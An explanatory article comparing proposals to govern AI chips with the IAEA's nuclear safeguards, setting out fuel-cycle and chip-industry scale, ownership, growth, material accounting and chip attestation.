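# Mass-produced AI chips and the state-controlled nuclear fuel cycle: how scale, private ownership and consumer demand limit control

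## Why are AI chips compared with nuclear material?

AI chips are the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. Few firms can make the most advanced ones, and the number a developer can obtain largely determines how capable its models will be. Some researchers therefore want governments to control AI through its chips, and they often cite the international system that keeps civilian nuclear material out of weapons as an example to follow. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) notes that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has also suggested a body for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear plants. A common objection is that the nuclear system developed around a small number of plants that states owned or closely controlled, while private companies make AI chips by the million and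 sell them to private buyers.

### The nuclear fuel cycle

The nuclear fuel cycle is the series of steps that turns uranium in the ground into electricity and then deals with the leftovers. The IAEA's 2011 brochure *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* describes uranium as about as common as tin and present in most rocks and soils. A mill close to the mine crushes the ore and chemically extracts the uranium as yellowcake, a powder that is more than 80 per cent uranium.

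Yellowcake still cannot fuel most reactors because of its mix of isotopes (atoms of one element that differ in weight). Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent U-238 and only 0.7 per cent U-235, the isotope whose atoms produce most of a reactor's heat by splitting. Most power plants need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent U-235. A conversion plant therefore turns the yellowcake into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and an enrichment plant feeds the gas into fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges. These push the heavier isotope towards the wall, so the operator can draw off gas richer in U-235. A fabrication plant then converts this gas back into an oxide, bakes it into pellets about a centimetre across, and packs them into long metal tubes. Bundles of these tubes, called fuel assemblies, go into the reactor.

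Fuel spends three to six years in the reactor. It comes out hot and highly radioactive, and the operator keeps it under water for some years before moving it to longer-term storage. In an "open" cycle, it is then treated as waste to be buried deep underground. In a "closed" cycle, a reprocessing plant chemically separates it into uranium, plutonium and waste products, which the IAEA puts at about 96, 1 and 3 per cent of spent fuel. A fabrication plant can then mix the recovered plutonium with uranium to make new reactor fuel, known as MOX.

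Two of these steps, enrichment and reprocessing, can produce material for a bomb. *Nuclear Proliferation Risks in Nuclear Energy Programs* (2018), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, explains that the centrifuges that enrich uranium to 4 per cent can also enrich it to weapons grade, usually about 90 per cent, and that some forms of reprocessing isolate plutonium. Reactors produce plutonium too, but it stays in the spent fuel until someone reprocesses it. The Hoover Institution counts the production of weapons-usable material among the hardest steps in making a bomb. A country that only wants electricity needs neither enrichment nor reprocessing, since it can buy fuel on the international market, where enrichment capacity exceeds demand. Most countries with reactors can therefore do without both kinds of plant, so anyone trying to stop the spread of weapons has few places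 to watch.

### What the IAEA does

Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and surveillance the IAEA uses to check for diversion, the removal of nuclear material from its declared place or use. Their main legal basis is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which requires every member state without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. Plant operators keep records of their material, the state reports to the IAEA, and inspectors compare the reports with what they find. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes much of this as ordinary accounting, with careful records of who produces the material, where it goes, how its holders use it and how they dispose of it. Serial numbers and remote monitoring support the records.

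In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. An agency that checks a state's declarations may still miss what the state has not declared. An optional agreement called the Additional Protocol is meant to close this gap. By October 2024, 155 states had signed one and 143 protocols were in force, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The IAEA also depends on the consent of the states it inspects and cannot shut down a plant remotely. Ansari (2026) stresses this limit in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* when comparing the IAEA with proposals for remote control of chips.

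Nuclear export controls are a separate system, which exporting countries coordinate through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They cover nuclear materials and equipment, including goods with other industrial uses. Proposals for AI chips borrow from both systems, often without identifying which one they are drawing on.

### From chip design to data centre

Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, leaves the manufacturing to others. Its H100 processor has 80 billion transistors. TSMC in Taiwan makes most AI chips, using lithography machines to print the circuits onto silicon wafers. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, can supply the machines needed for the most advanced work. Besides TSMC, Ansari lists only Samsung and Intel as leading-edge manufacturers.

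The processor needs very fast memory beside it, which memory makers produce as stacks of thin chips. A packaging plant joins the stacks and the processor on a common base to make a finished accelerator. An accelerator does little alone, so a server manufacturer mounts several, commonly eight, in a machine with ordinary processors, power supplies and network connections. A data centre operator links the servers with fast cables and provides electricity and cooling. Training a leading model often takes thousands of accelerators working as one cluster.

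AI chips have no equivalent of low-enriched nuclear fuel, which serves civilian buyers and is useless for a weapon without further processing. The same chip can train a model for drug research or one for cyberattacks, and how it is used leaves no mark on the hardware.

The word "chip" also covers many products that nobody proposes to track, such as the processor in a phone or the controller in a washing machine. Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" to mean high-end data-centre chips intended for AI work, and recommend leaving small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing uncontrolled. Google's TPUs and Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are both data-centre chips of this kind. GPUs, or graphics processing units, were first made for drawing images, and AI researchers began using them seriously around 2010 to 2012. Manufacturers still sell consumer GPUs for games and home computers, and these can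 also run AI software, so the boundary of the controlled category is less clear than the name "AI chip" implies.

### The case for the comparison

Sastry and colleagues start by contrasting chips with the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are information that costs almost nothing to copy, while computing power, or "compute", comes from physical objects. A large cluster of chips is detectable because it draws a lot of electricity and fills a large building. Compute is also excludable, since a seller can refuse to supply chips. It can be measured in operations per second, and its supply chain passes through very few companies.

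A diagram in an appendix to their paper compares the two technologies. On the nuclear side, mining and milling produce yellowcake, which enrichment turns into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. On the AI side, fabrication produces chips, and training on those chips produces a model below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and outsiders could monitor both at certain points. The chip industry even looks easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chip production depend on a single firm, while each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

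Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states should "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and small pariah states. They reason that the amount of compute largely determines what a model can do, much as the amount of fissile material affects the yield of a bomb. They cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between a model's compute and its scores on standard benchmarks. Under their scheme, the seller of high-end chips would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Officers would visit the sites, tamper-evident cameras would show that the chips were still there, and owners would have to prove that they had put obsolete chips out of use.

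The two papers draw the comparison differently. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the chip as the dangerous material. Sastry and colleagues put it in the place of yellowcake in their diagram, but add in a footnote that the fit is inexact, since chips do the processing and data is what they process. On that reading, a chip resembles a centrifuge and a data centre resembles an enrichment plant. The centrifuge seems to be the better match, and this matters for inspection. Nuclear accounting works as well as it does partly because inspectors can learn something from the material itself, such as that uranium has been enriched to an alarming 90 per cent. If they find a chip in its declared rack, they learn only that nobody has moved it.

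Sastry and colleagues list further limits to the comparison. Chips emit no radiation, so border detectors cannot detect them, and much of the technical equipment that inspectors use for uranium has no equivalent for chips. The nuclear regime also took decades and several international crises to build. They still see it as a proof of concept, because governments have managed to control a sought-after dual-use technology across the world for a long time, though imperfectly.

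### The case against it

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, rejects the comparison for three reasons. First, AI is a general-purpose technology, useful in nearly every sector, whereas the most consequential use of nuclear technology is the bomb. Second, AI's strategic value is a matter of degree. An old AI model gives a state little advantage over rivals with newer ones, while even a crude, old nuclear weapon transforms a state's position. Third, the article argues, AI has no input that governments can keep from people as they can plutonium and enriched uranium.

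The argument about exclusion is weaker than the other two. The article attributes nuclear scarcity to finite, geographically concentrated raw materials, but uranium ore is found all over the world. Plants that can enrich uranium or separate plutonium are scarce, and leading-edge chip factories are scarce in much the same way. The reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China are better evidence for the article's argument. It also notes that Chinese manufacturers may catch up and that better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. These are reasons to expect control to weaken over time, but they don't show that there is nothing to control.

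Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that AI and nuclear technology both need finite physical inputs, and they report that the United States and China together hold more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Their main objection to the analogy is that nuclear technology has a hard line between civil and military use and AI has none. They overstate the distinction by saying that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, since it is used to make MOX fuel for civilian reactors. The distinction still holds, because an inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but no comparable measurement can separate a peaceful AI model from a harmful one.

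Advocates and critics of the comparison both acknowledge the difficulty that trained models pose. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), others can copy the model freely and run it with far less computing power than its training took. By contrast, someone who knows how to design a nuclear bomb still needs fissile material to build one.

### Scale, ownership and demand

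Most of these objections concern what control of chips would achieve. If dangerous models need few chips, or leak anyway, even a perfect record of every AI chip might prevent little. A different objection is that governments might be unable to run such a system, because nuclear safeguards suit a few state-controlled plants, while AI chips are mass-produced and privately owned. This objection is usually presented as a single claim, but it combines three, any one of which could be true without the others.

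One objection to controlling AI chips like nuclear material is that control requires a reliable count, and nobody could keep one for millions of small objects that change hands and can travel in a suitcase. However, Hendrycks and colleagues observe that most AI computing power is in large data centres, which would make the task much smaller than the number of chips suggests. Each chip is also a separate object that can carry a serial number, unlike uranium gas in a pipe.

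Some argue that inspectors will not get access to AI chips because private companies own them. Vermeer recounts that states shaped nuclear governance from the start and gave private parties little say in it. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a government commission ownership of all fissionable material, and UNIDIR's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2023) still describes nuclear activities as typically under "highly national control". AI, by contrast, developed in companies. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. But states never ran the nuclear industry entirely by themselves. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005) describes a Finnish power plant that bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies within two years. It also presents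 the enrichment firm Urenco as a success of commercial management under a joint committee of governments. Private ownership alone therefore did not prevent safeguards, but it is unclear whether governments have, or could obtain, the same control over the owners of data centres.

The third claim is that demand for AI chips will make governments reluctant to restrict them. Few voters or businesses notice restrictions on enriched uranium. Restrictions on AI chips affect some of the world's most valuable companies and their customers, and they also affect ordinary households where the controlled chips overlap with gaming hardware. Vermeer takes a warning from the American attempt to restrict exports of encryption products, which set national security against commercial interests and eventually failed. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because much of what the government tried to restrict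 was software and published knowledge, while chips are physical goods. But the warning that industries resist controls on what they sell applies to hardware too.

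## How do the two industries differ in size, sites and owners?

All three claims assume that the nuclear fuel cycle is small and public while the chip industry is large and private. The gap in money and growth is very large. The gap in the number of owners and sites is narrower, and manufacturing is more concentrated in the chip industry. The table gives enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which measure the effort needed to separate U-235 from U-238.

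| | Nuclear fuel cycle | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | Four companies do almost all enrichment | Five companies design most AI chips, and one (TSMC) makes nearly all of them |
| Plants | 10 for conversion and 21 for enrichment, of which 12 are large | Mainly TSMC's factories in Taiwan |
| Output | Capacity to convert about 62,000 tonnes of uranium a year and to do about 60 million SWU of enrichment | About 20 million chips up to the end of 2025; about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 |
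| Sales | About $8–10 billion a year for enrichment | $89 billion in one quarter for Nvidia's data-centre business |
| Owners | Mostly states in enrichment; about half private in conversion | Companies; five American ones own 71% of the computing power |
| Buyers | Electricity companies, often on long contracts | Cloud companies, some AI developers and many smaller firms |
| Sites of use | Reactors, among the 1,300 or so facilities and other locations that IAEA inspectors cover | About 1,300 very large data centres, plus smaller sites that nobody has counted |
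| Growth | Demand in 2040 somewhere between 11% below and 97% above that of 2020 | New computing power doubles about every nine months |

### The fuel-cycle plants

The plant counts come from WISE Uranium Project's *World Nuclear Fuel Facilities*, a list dated 9 January 2026 that gives each plant's controller and nominal capacity. Excluding plants marked as closed, it includes 10 conversion plants in 8 countries, 21 enrichment plants in 14 countries, 31 fuel fabrication plants and 6 MOX fuel plants, for a total of 68.

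Twelve of the enrichment plants have 99.5 per cent of the listed capacity. Rosatom runs four of them in Russia, Urenco runs four (in Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States), CNNC runs two in China, and France and Japan have one each. The other nine, which include plants in Iran, Pakistan and North Korea, hardly matter to the fuel market, but some of them are among the sites that worry inspectors most. North Korea's plant at Yongbyon is listed at 8,000 SWU a year, less than a thousandth of the capacity of Rosatom's largest plant, yet North Korea has nuclear weapons.

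The number of operating plants is probably somewhat lower than the count suggests. Nominal capacity is what a plant could process in a year, and a plant may process much less or nothing. The only American conversion plant, at Metropolis in Illinois, shut in 2017 and restarted in 2023, according to The Northern Miner's *Breaking the West’s uranium enrichment bottleneck*. Some entries are also old, such as a Belgian MOX plant still marked "to be closed in 2015".

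The WISE Uranium Project's list has no reprocessing plants, although reprocessing is the other step that can yield bomb material. Its MOX entries give some idea of how few places handle separated plutonium on an industrial scale. The largest plant, Orano's at Marcoule in France, can make 195 tonnes of fuel a year and gets its plutonium from Orano's reprocessing plant at La Hague in Normandy.

### Who owns the plants

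Enrichment comes close to the usual picture of a state-controlled industry. Rosatom is a Russian state corporation, CNNC is a Chinese state company, and the French state is Orano's majority shareholder. Urenco has mixed ownership, with the British and Dutch governments each owning a third and the German utilities RWE and E.ON owning the rest, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco reports order book at record levels*. Urenco has a yearly capacity of 17.6 million SWU by WISE Uranium Project's figures, so the utilities' third is about a tenth of the world's enrichment capacity.

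State control is much less common in conversion. Honeywell and General Atomics, two American companies, each own half of the Metropolis plant. Cameco, whose shares trade in Toronto and New York, runs the Canadian plant, and Westinghouse has the British one. These three plants account for about 48 per cent of the listed conversion capacity. Private companies, including Westinghouse and Global Nuclear Fuel, also make much of the West's reactor fuel. "State-controlled" therefore describes enrichment, the step that can produce weapons-grade uranium, much better than it describes conversion or fuel fabrication.

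The customers are also a small group. Urenco supplies just over 50, in more than 20 countries. At the end of 2025 it had €21.3 billion in orders, with contracts running into the 2040s. An inspector could learn from a few sellers' contracts where most of the next year's enriched uranium was going.

### What enrichment sells for

Two estimates of the world's enrichment capacity differ by more than 9 million SWU a year. *More than We Need* (Macdonald, 2021), a study for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, gives capacities for 2020 that add up to 61.7 million SWU a year. The WISE Uranium Project's list is more recent but adds up to only 52.2 million.

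China accounts for most of the gap. The WISE list gives CNNC 1.5 million SWU, while Macdonald gives it 7.5 million and reports that China was adding enough capacity each year to supply ten to fifteen more reactors. The lower figure is very unlikely to be right. The Northern Miner equates 2.5 million SWU with the yearly needs of about 18 large reactors, or about 140,000 SWU each. At that rate, 1.5 million SWU would supply about eleven reactors, but China has more than fifty and intends to enrich all its own fuel.

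Russia accounts for another 3.7 million of the difference, with 24.3 million SWU on the WISE list and 28 million in Macdonald's table. This gap is harder to settle because the Northern Miner, using American government data, puts Russia's share of world capacity at about 44 per cent, which is compatible with either figure once the Chinese entry is corrected. For Japan, the WISE list has the higher figure. It gives the country's two plants 1.25 million SWU, while Macdonald counts only 75,000 because the main plant was changing its centrifuges.

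The sources nearly agree on Urenco. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* gives slightly higher figures than WISE for the Dutch, German and American plants, a total difference of about half a million SWU. Correcting only the Chinese figure brings the WISE total to 58.2 million SWU, so 60 million is a reasonable round number for the start of this decade. If China has kept building at the pace Macdonald described, the total today is closer to 70 million SWU.

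Enrichment prices have risen to about $160 per SWU, from around $40 before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A capacity of 60 million SWU would bring in $9.6 billion a year if it were fully used and all sold at $160, but not all plants run full and not all output sells at the current price. Macdonald puts demand in 2020 at 51 million SWU, which would be worth $8.2 billion at $160.

This can be checked against Urenco's 2025 revenue of €2.09 billion (about $2.4 billion), earned with roughly 30 per cent of the world's capacity. If the other producers earned at the same rate, the industry would take in about $8 billion. Much of that total is notional, because CNNC and Rosatom supply their own countries' reactors and need not charge the market price. Before 2022, the same calculation would have given $2–2.5 billion.

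In August 2026 Fortune reported, in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, that Nvidia's sales were $96.2 billion in the quarter that ended in July, including $89 billion to data centres. At that rate, Nvidia's data-centre business takes in as much every eight to ten days as the world's enrichment plants do in a year. The comparison leaves out uranium mining, fuel fabrication and reactors' electricity sales, which would all raise the nuclear figure. It also leaves out every chip company except Nvidia.

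### How many AI chips there are

The best public counts of AI chips come from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI hardware and economics. According to its *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. Nvidia sold about half of them. Google came second with its TPUs, most of which it keeps for its own data centres, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei had smaller shares.

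These are estimates, because chip companies don't regularly publish how many chips they sell. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's unit sales by splitting the company's AI hardware revenue in each quarter among the chip models on sale, then dividing each model's share by its likely price.

Nvidia's own figures can be used to check Epoch AI's model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These are fairly close for an outsider's estimates, though the Blackwell figure is 15 per cent below Nvidia's, a gap of nearly half a million chips.

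Huang said 6 million Blackwells, but he was counting pieces of processor silicon, and each Blackwell package holds two. Anyone who writes a rule about "chips" must first decide whether to count packages or pieces of silicon.

The evidence for other companies is thinner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges for individual chips, most with a top about twice the bottom, and states that its figures for Amazon are the least certain. It counts chips delivered since 2022 (later for some designers) and does not subtract those that owners have scrapped. The true number in service could therefore be lower than 20 million, though not by much, because most of the chips are new. The count also excludes gaming GPUs. Including them would make the task far larger, since Jon Peddie Research's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* reports shipments of 12.5 million graphics cards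 in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

The chips also differ greatly in computing power, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents. They divide the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second by the number an H100 can do, then multiply by the number of chips. A million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, each rated at about 2.3 times the speed of an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure ignores differences in memory and networking, which can greatly affect performance in practice.

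On this measure, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million. A few months later, in April 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* put Google's holdings at about 5 million, or roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a stock of around 20 million at the end of 2025. The number of physical chips is about the same, but only because older, weaker chips happen to offset the newer ones.

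The total is much higher now. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart based on such estimates, shows that the five designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If shipments have since followed the trend of doubling every nine months, the stock passed 40 million around September 2026.

### How fast each industry grows

The nine-month figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which tracks the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. That power has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth can also jump within a single quarter. Broadcom, which turns Google's TPU designs into finished chips, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

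Computing power grows faster than the number of chips a government would have to register, because much of the growth comes from better chips. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of a single chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the number of chips grows about 1.6-fold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found the same split in the largest clusters, where the number of chips and the performance of each chip both rose 1.6-fold a year. At that rate the number of chips doubles about every eighteen months, which is half as fast as computing power but still very fast for anything that inspectors must track.

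Enrichment grows far more slowly. Macdonald's forecasts for world demand in 2040 range from 45 million to 101 million SWU, compared with 51 million in 2020. Demand would not quite double in twenty years even under the highest forecast. Urenco's current building programme will add 2.5 million SWU, about 14 per cent of its capacity. The company approved the first part of the expansion at its Dutch plant in 2023 and expects the second to start operating in 2030.

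This difference in pace may matter more for control than the difference in numbers. The IAEA can design its inspections around a new enrichment plant while the owner is still building it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of the year. An inventory that took a year to compile would have missed most of that stock by the time it was finished. But fast growth also has an advantage for a controller. If new chips had to be registered at the factory from some date on, the register would cover most of the world's AI computing power within two or three years, even if nobody traced the older chips.

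### Who owns the chips, and where they are

Almost all AI chips belong to companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* is the source of the usual estimate that private companies own about 80 per cent of AI computing power, but its dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. Newer data suggest that the estimate may be too low. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. These companies, known as hyperscalers, have the largest fleets of data centres. Other private firms, such as the cloud company CoreWeave and Elon Musk's SpaceX, own some of the rest.

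Ownership of AI computing power is private but fairly concentrated, and it has become more so. Five American companies hold 71 per cent. Enrichment is more concentrated still, with Macdonald putting the combined market share of four companies at 99.5 per cent. A government that could get reliable records from the five American companies would know where most of the world's AI computing power was.

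The remaining 29 per cent, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, is harder to oversee. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, probably the largest user among AI developers, was then using about 1.7 million. The remainder could have supported three companies with as much computing power as OpenAI. Other large, visible owners, including CoreWeave and SpaceX, hold some of it, and Chinese companies hold a little over 5 per cent of the world total. Public data do not show who owns much of the rest. Nuclear safeguards also have to deal with small sites, but these are only a handful of plants, and intelligence agencies watch most of them closely.

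Companies that use AI chips often do not own them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on, and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. Five leading developers together used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a third of the total. The rest served other cloud customers, advertising and recommendation systems, and many other purposes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that ownership can also be hard to define, because a technology company may share a data centre with outside investors through a joint venture, or pledge it as security for a loan. An electricity company that buys enriched uranium, by contrast, nearly always uses it in its own reactor.

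AI computing is more concentrated by country than enrichment. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes for itself. Russia, the largest enricher, has about 44 per cent of the enrichment market. Chinese companies own 5 per cent of AI computing power, less than the share located in China, but the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Adding them would raise the ownership share to between 8 and 9 per cent, closing most of the gap.

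Nobody has published a full count of the buildings that hold AI chips. CRN's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit 1,300 With AWS, Google, Microsoft Owning Over Half* reports an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, of about 1,300 large data centres run by hyperscale companies. This happens to be close to the number of facilities and other locations the IAEA checked in 2024. The estimate is only a rough guide to the number of sites with AI chips. It includes many data centres that hold few or none, since hyperscale data centres also run email, shops and ordinary business software, and it leaves out universities, small cloud companies and firms that keep a few servers in their own buildings.

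AI data centres concentrate many chips in one place. SpaceX's Colossus, which xAI built in Tennessee, already had 200,000 chips in 2024, about 1 per cent of all the chips the five designers had shipped by the end of 2025. An inspector could learn more from one visit there than from visits to hundreds of small owners.

### Where the chip industry is the more concentrated

Chips are easier to control than nuclear material before they are sold, because their production is more concentrated. Besides the bottlenecks at TSMC and ASML, there are only three main makers of the fast memory that AI chips need: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that this concentration makes chips easier to monitor than nuclear material, since each nuclear dual-use item has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

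The two sets of figures differ in scope. The nuclear one covers equipment such as special valves and machine tools, much of which other industries also buy, while the chip one covers the steps in the supply chain with the fewest suppliers. *Five quick takeaways on the chip supply chain*, from ETO, a research group at Georgetown University, covers 274 companies involved in producing advanced chips, and a list of everything they sell would look much more like the nuclear one. Comparing the central steps is fairer. Enrichment has four large producers and leading-edge chip manufacture has essentially one, so Belfield's conclusion still holds, but less strongly.

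The key chip companies are in the United States and in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which Belfield counts as American allies. By contrast, the largest uranium enrichment company is Russian and the fastest-growing one is Chinese.

The main exception is Huawei, which makes its Ascend chips through a separate chain of suppliers because American export controls stop it from using TSMC. Its chips made up about 6 per cent of the AI chips shipped in 2025, but a much smaller share of computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. A control system that relied on TSMC would miss Huawei's chips, but for now that would leave out little computing power.

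AI chips are also a tiny part of the chip industry's output. Belfield and his co-authors estimated in 2024 that they made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips, which need the most advanced manufacturing, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. The share has probably risen since, because AI chip production has grown so quickly. A rule confined to AI accelerators would still apply to only a few production lines.

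The chips disperse after they leave the factory. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a company that builds servers rather than the one that will run them. According to a 2023 estimate cited by Epoch AI, servers that Nvidia packaged itself brought in only about a fifth of its data-centre revenue. Dell, Supermicro and other firms assembled or sold most of the rest. Weeks or months can then pass before a data centre switches the chips on. After that, the owner may rent them by the hour to customers in other countries or sell them when a better model comes out, and none of this has to involve TSMC or Nvidia.

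## Can chips be counted the way nuclear material is?

Someone would have to track chips through every sale and move after they leave the factory. Nuclear safeguards do this for uranium and plutonium with bookkeeping, backed by measurement and inspection. Bulk accounting covers loose material such as powder, liquid or gas, while item accounting covers separate objects such as fuel assemblies. Chips are separate objects, so they are easier to count than plutonium in a tank. The harder part is keeping the records accurate as chips are resold, repaired and scrapped.

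### How states and inspectors keep nuclear accounts

The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) explains that every state with a safeguards agreement must set up and maintain its own accounting system for nuclear material. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, this system must be able to report at any time how much material the country holds and where it has moved. Domestic licensing and inspection normally support the system. The IAEA therefore checks national records and does not have to keep accounts for the whole world itself.

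Each national system divides the country into material balance areas. An area is often a plant or part of one, and its operator must be able to record everything that enters and leaves. The operator keeps a general ledger with separate accounts for uranium, thorium and plutonium. Each entry identifies the material and gives the date, the measurements behind the figure and, where relevant, the areas that sent and received the material. The running total, called the book inventory, is the amount that should be in the area.

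The state passes the figures on in a fixed format. A four-character code describes the material, so that an inspector can tell fresh fuel assemblies from powder in a drum. A separate letter shows where the figure came from. "M" means that the operator measured the batch in that area, and "L" means that the operator accepted the label's record of a measurement made elsewhere.

The operator periodically takes a physical inventory, which closes one accounting period and opens the next. Inspectors visit during the inventory or soon after it and compare the operator's list of items with the state's reports. Working from the list, they may count items, weigh containers, measure radiation through container walls or send samples to a laboratory.

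The agency also matches reports of shipments with reports of receipts. If one plant reports sending 40 fuel assemblies, another plant, at home or abroad, should report receiving 40. Twice a year the IAEA tells member states the results and asks them to look into any problems.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. For example, a reactor may run for 18 months without refuelling, and inspectors can leave the core sealed throughout. During that time they rely on the list of fuel assemblies from the last loading, and they check the assemblies themselves when the operator next opens the core.

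### Material unaccounted for

At the end of each period, the difference between the books and the stocktaking is the material unaccounted for, or MUF. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the equation, which in plain words is:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 260 kg at the end. According to its records, it should have 300 kg, so its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 40 kg. The IAEA defines a significant quantity of plutonium as 8 kg, approximately the amount from which someone could make a bomb, so the MUF is five significant quantities.

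Whether those 40 kg are alarming depends on how accurately the plant can measure. Staff cannot count plutonium in solution, so they may have to calculate the mass of solution in a tank from its volume and density, then send a sample to a laboratory to find the plutonium concentration. Every step adds a small error, and other substances in the sample can interfere with the instruments. The Department of Energy therefore expects a bulk plant to report some MUF even when nothing is wrong. In an area that handles only countable items, MUF should be zero, and any other figure calls for an investigation.

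At a large plant, even a small percentage error is a lot of plutonium. Spent fuel is about 1 per cent plutonium, so a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of fuel a year separates about 8 tonnes of plutonium. If the uncertainty in its yearly balance were 1 per cent of that, it would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A shortfall of 40 kg could then be ordinary measurement error, or someone could have taken enough plutonium for five bombs.

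The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is larger than 80 kg. If the 80 kg is treated as one standard deviation, and inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss while accepting a false alarm in 5 per cent of balances, they can detect only losses of about 3.3 standard deviations or more, or roughly 260 kg. For them to detect the loss of a single significant quantity with the same confidence, the plant would have to reduce its uncertainty to about 0.03 per cent.

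Closing the balance more often helps up to a point. The plant handles about 670 kg a month, and 1 per cent of that is less than 7 kg. But if a badly calibrated instrument at the exit reads 1 per cent too high every month, the twelve errors add up to the same 80 kg. This is one reason inspectors check the operator's instruments against known standards and use seals and cameras as well as the balance.

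An operator can also make the balance look perfect by calculating one of its terms instead of measuring it. If the plant calculates the plutonium in its waste by subtracting everything else from its receipts, MUF will be zero even if plutonium is missing. Similarly, if a chip owner fills in the yearly stocktaking by copying the registry, whether carelessly or to deceive, the two will always agree even if chips are missing.

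### The identity of a chip

Chips can be counted without measurement error. A data centre that started the year with 50,000 chips, received 8,000 and sent out 3,000 should have 55,000. If staff find 54,940, then 60 are missing. The serial numbers also show which 60 they are and who last reported having them, a record that doesn't exist for a missing kilogram of plutonium.

This advantage depends on the identity being hard to fake. A serial number on a label is weak evidence, because anyone can move or copy the label. In a smuggling case that American prosecutors brought in 2026, the defendants allegedly put serial-number stickers on dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

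A cryptographic identity is much stronger than a serial number. The maker puts a secret key in the chip. In a procedure called attestation, a checker sends the chip a fresh challenge that only a device with that key can answer correctly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests using serial numbers as a quick screen and attestation as the confirmation. Attestation works only on a chip that is switched on, so for chips in a crate or a warehouse the accountant has to rely on labels, much like the nuclear operator who enters an "L".

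The technology seems to have advanced since the early registry proposals. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues still called it an open question how to add a unique identifier to each chip cheaply and without damaging it. They mentioned one possibility, a "physically unclonable function", which uses tiny differences between individual devices as a fingerprint. Avellar and Grunewald write that advanced AI chips already contain unique cryptographic identifiers.

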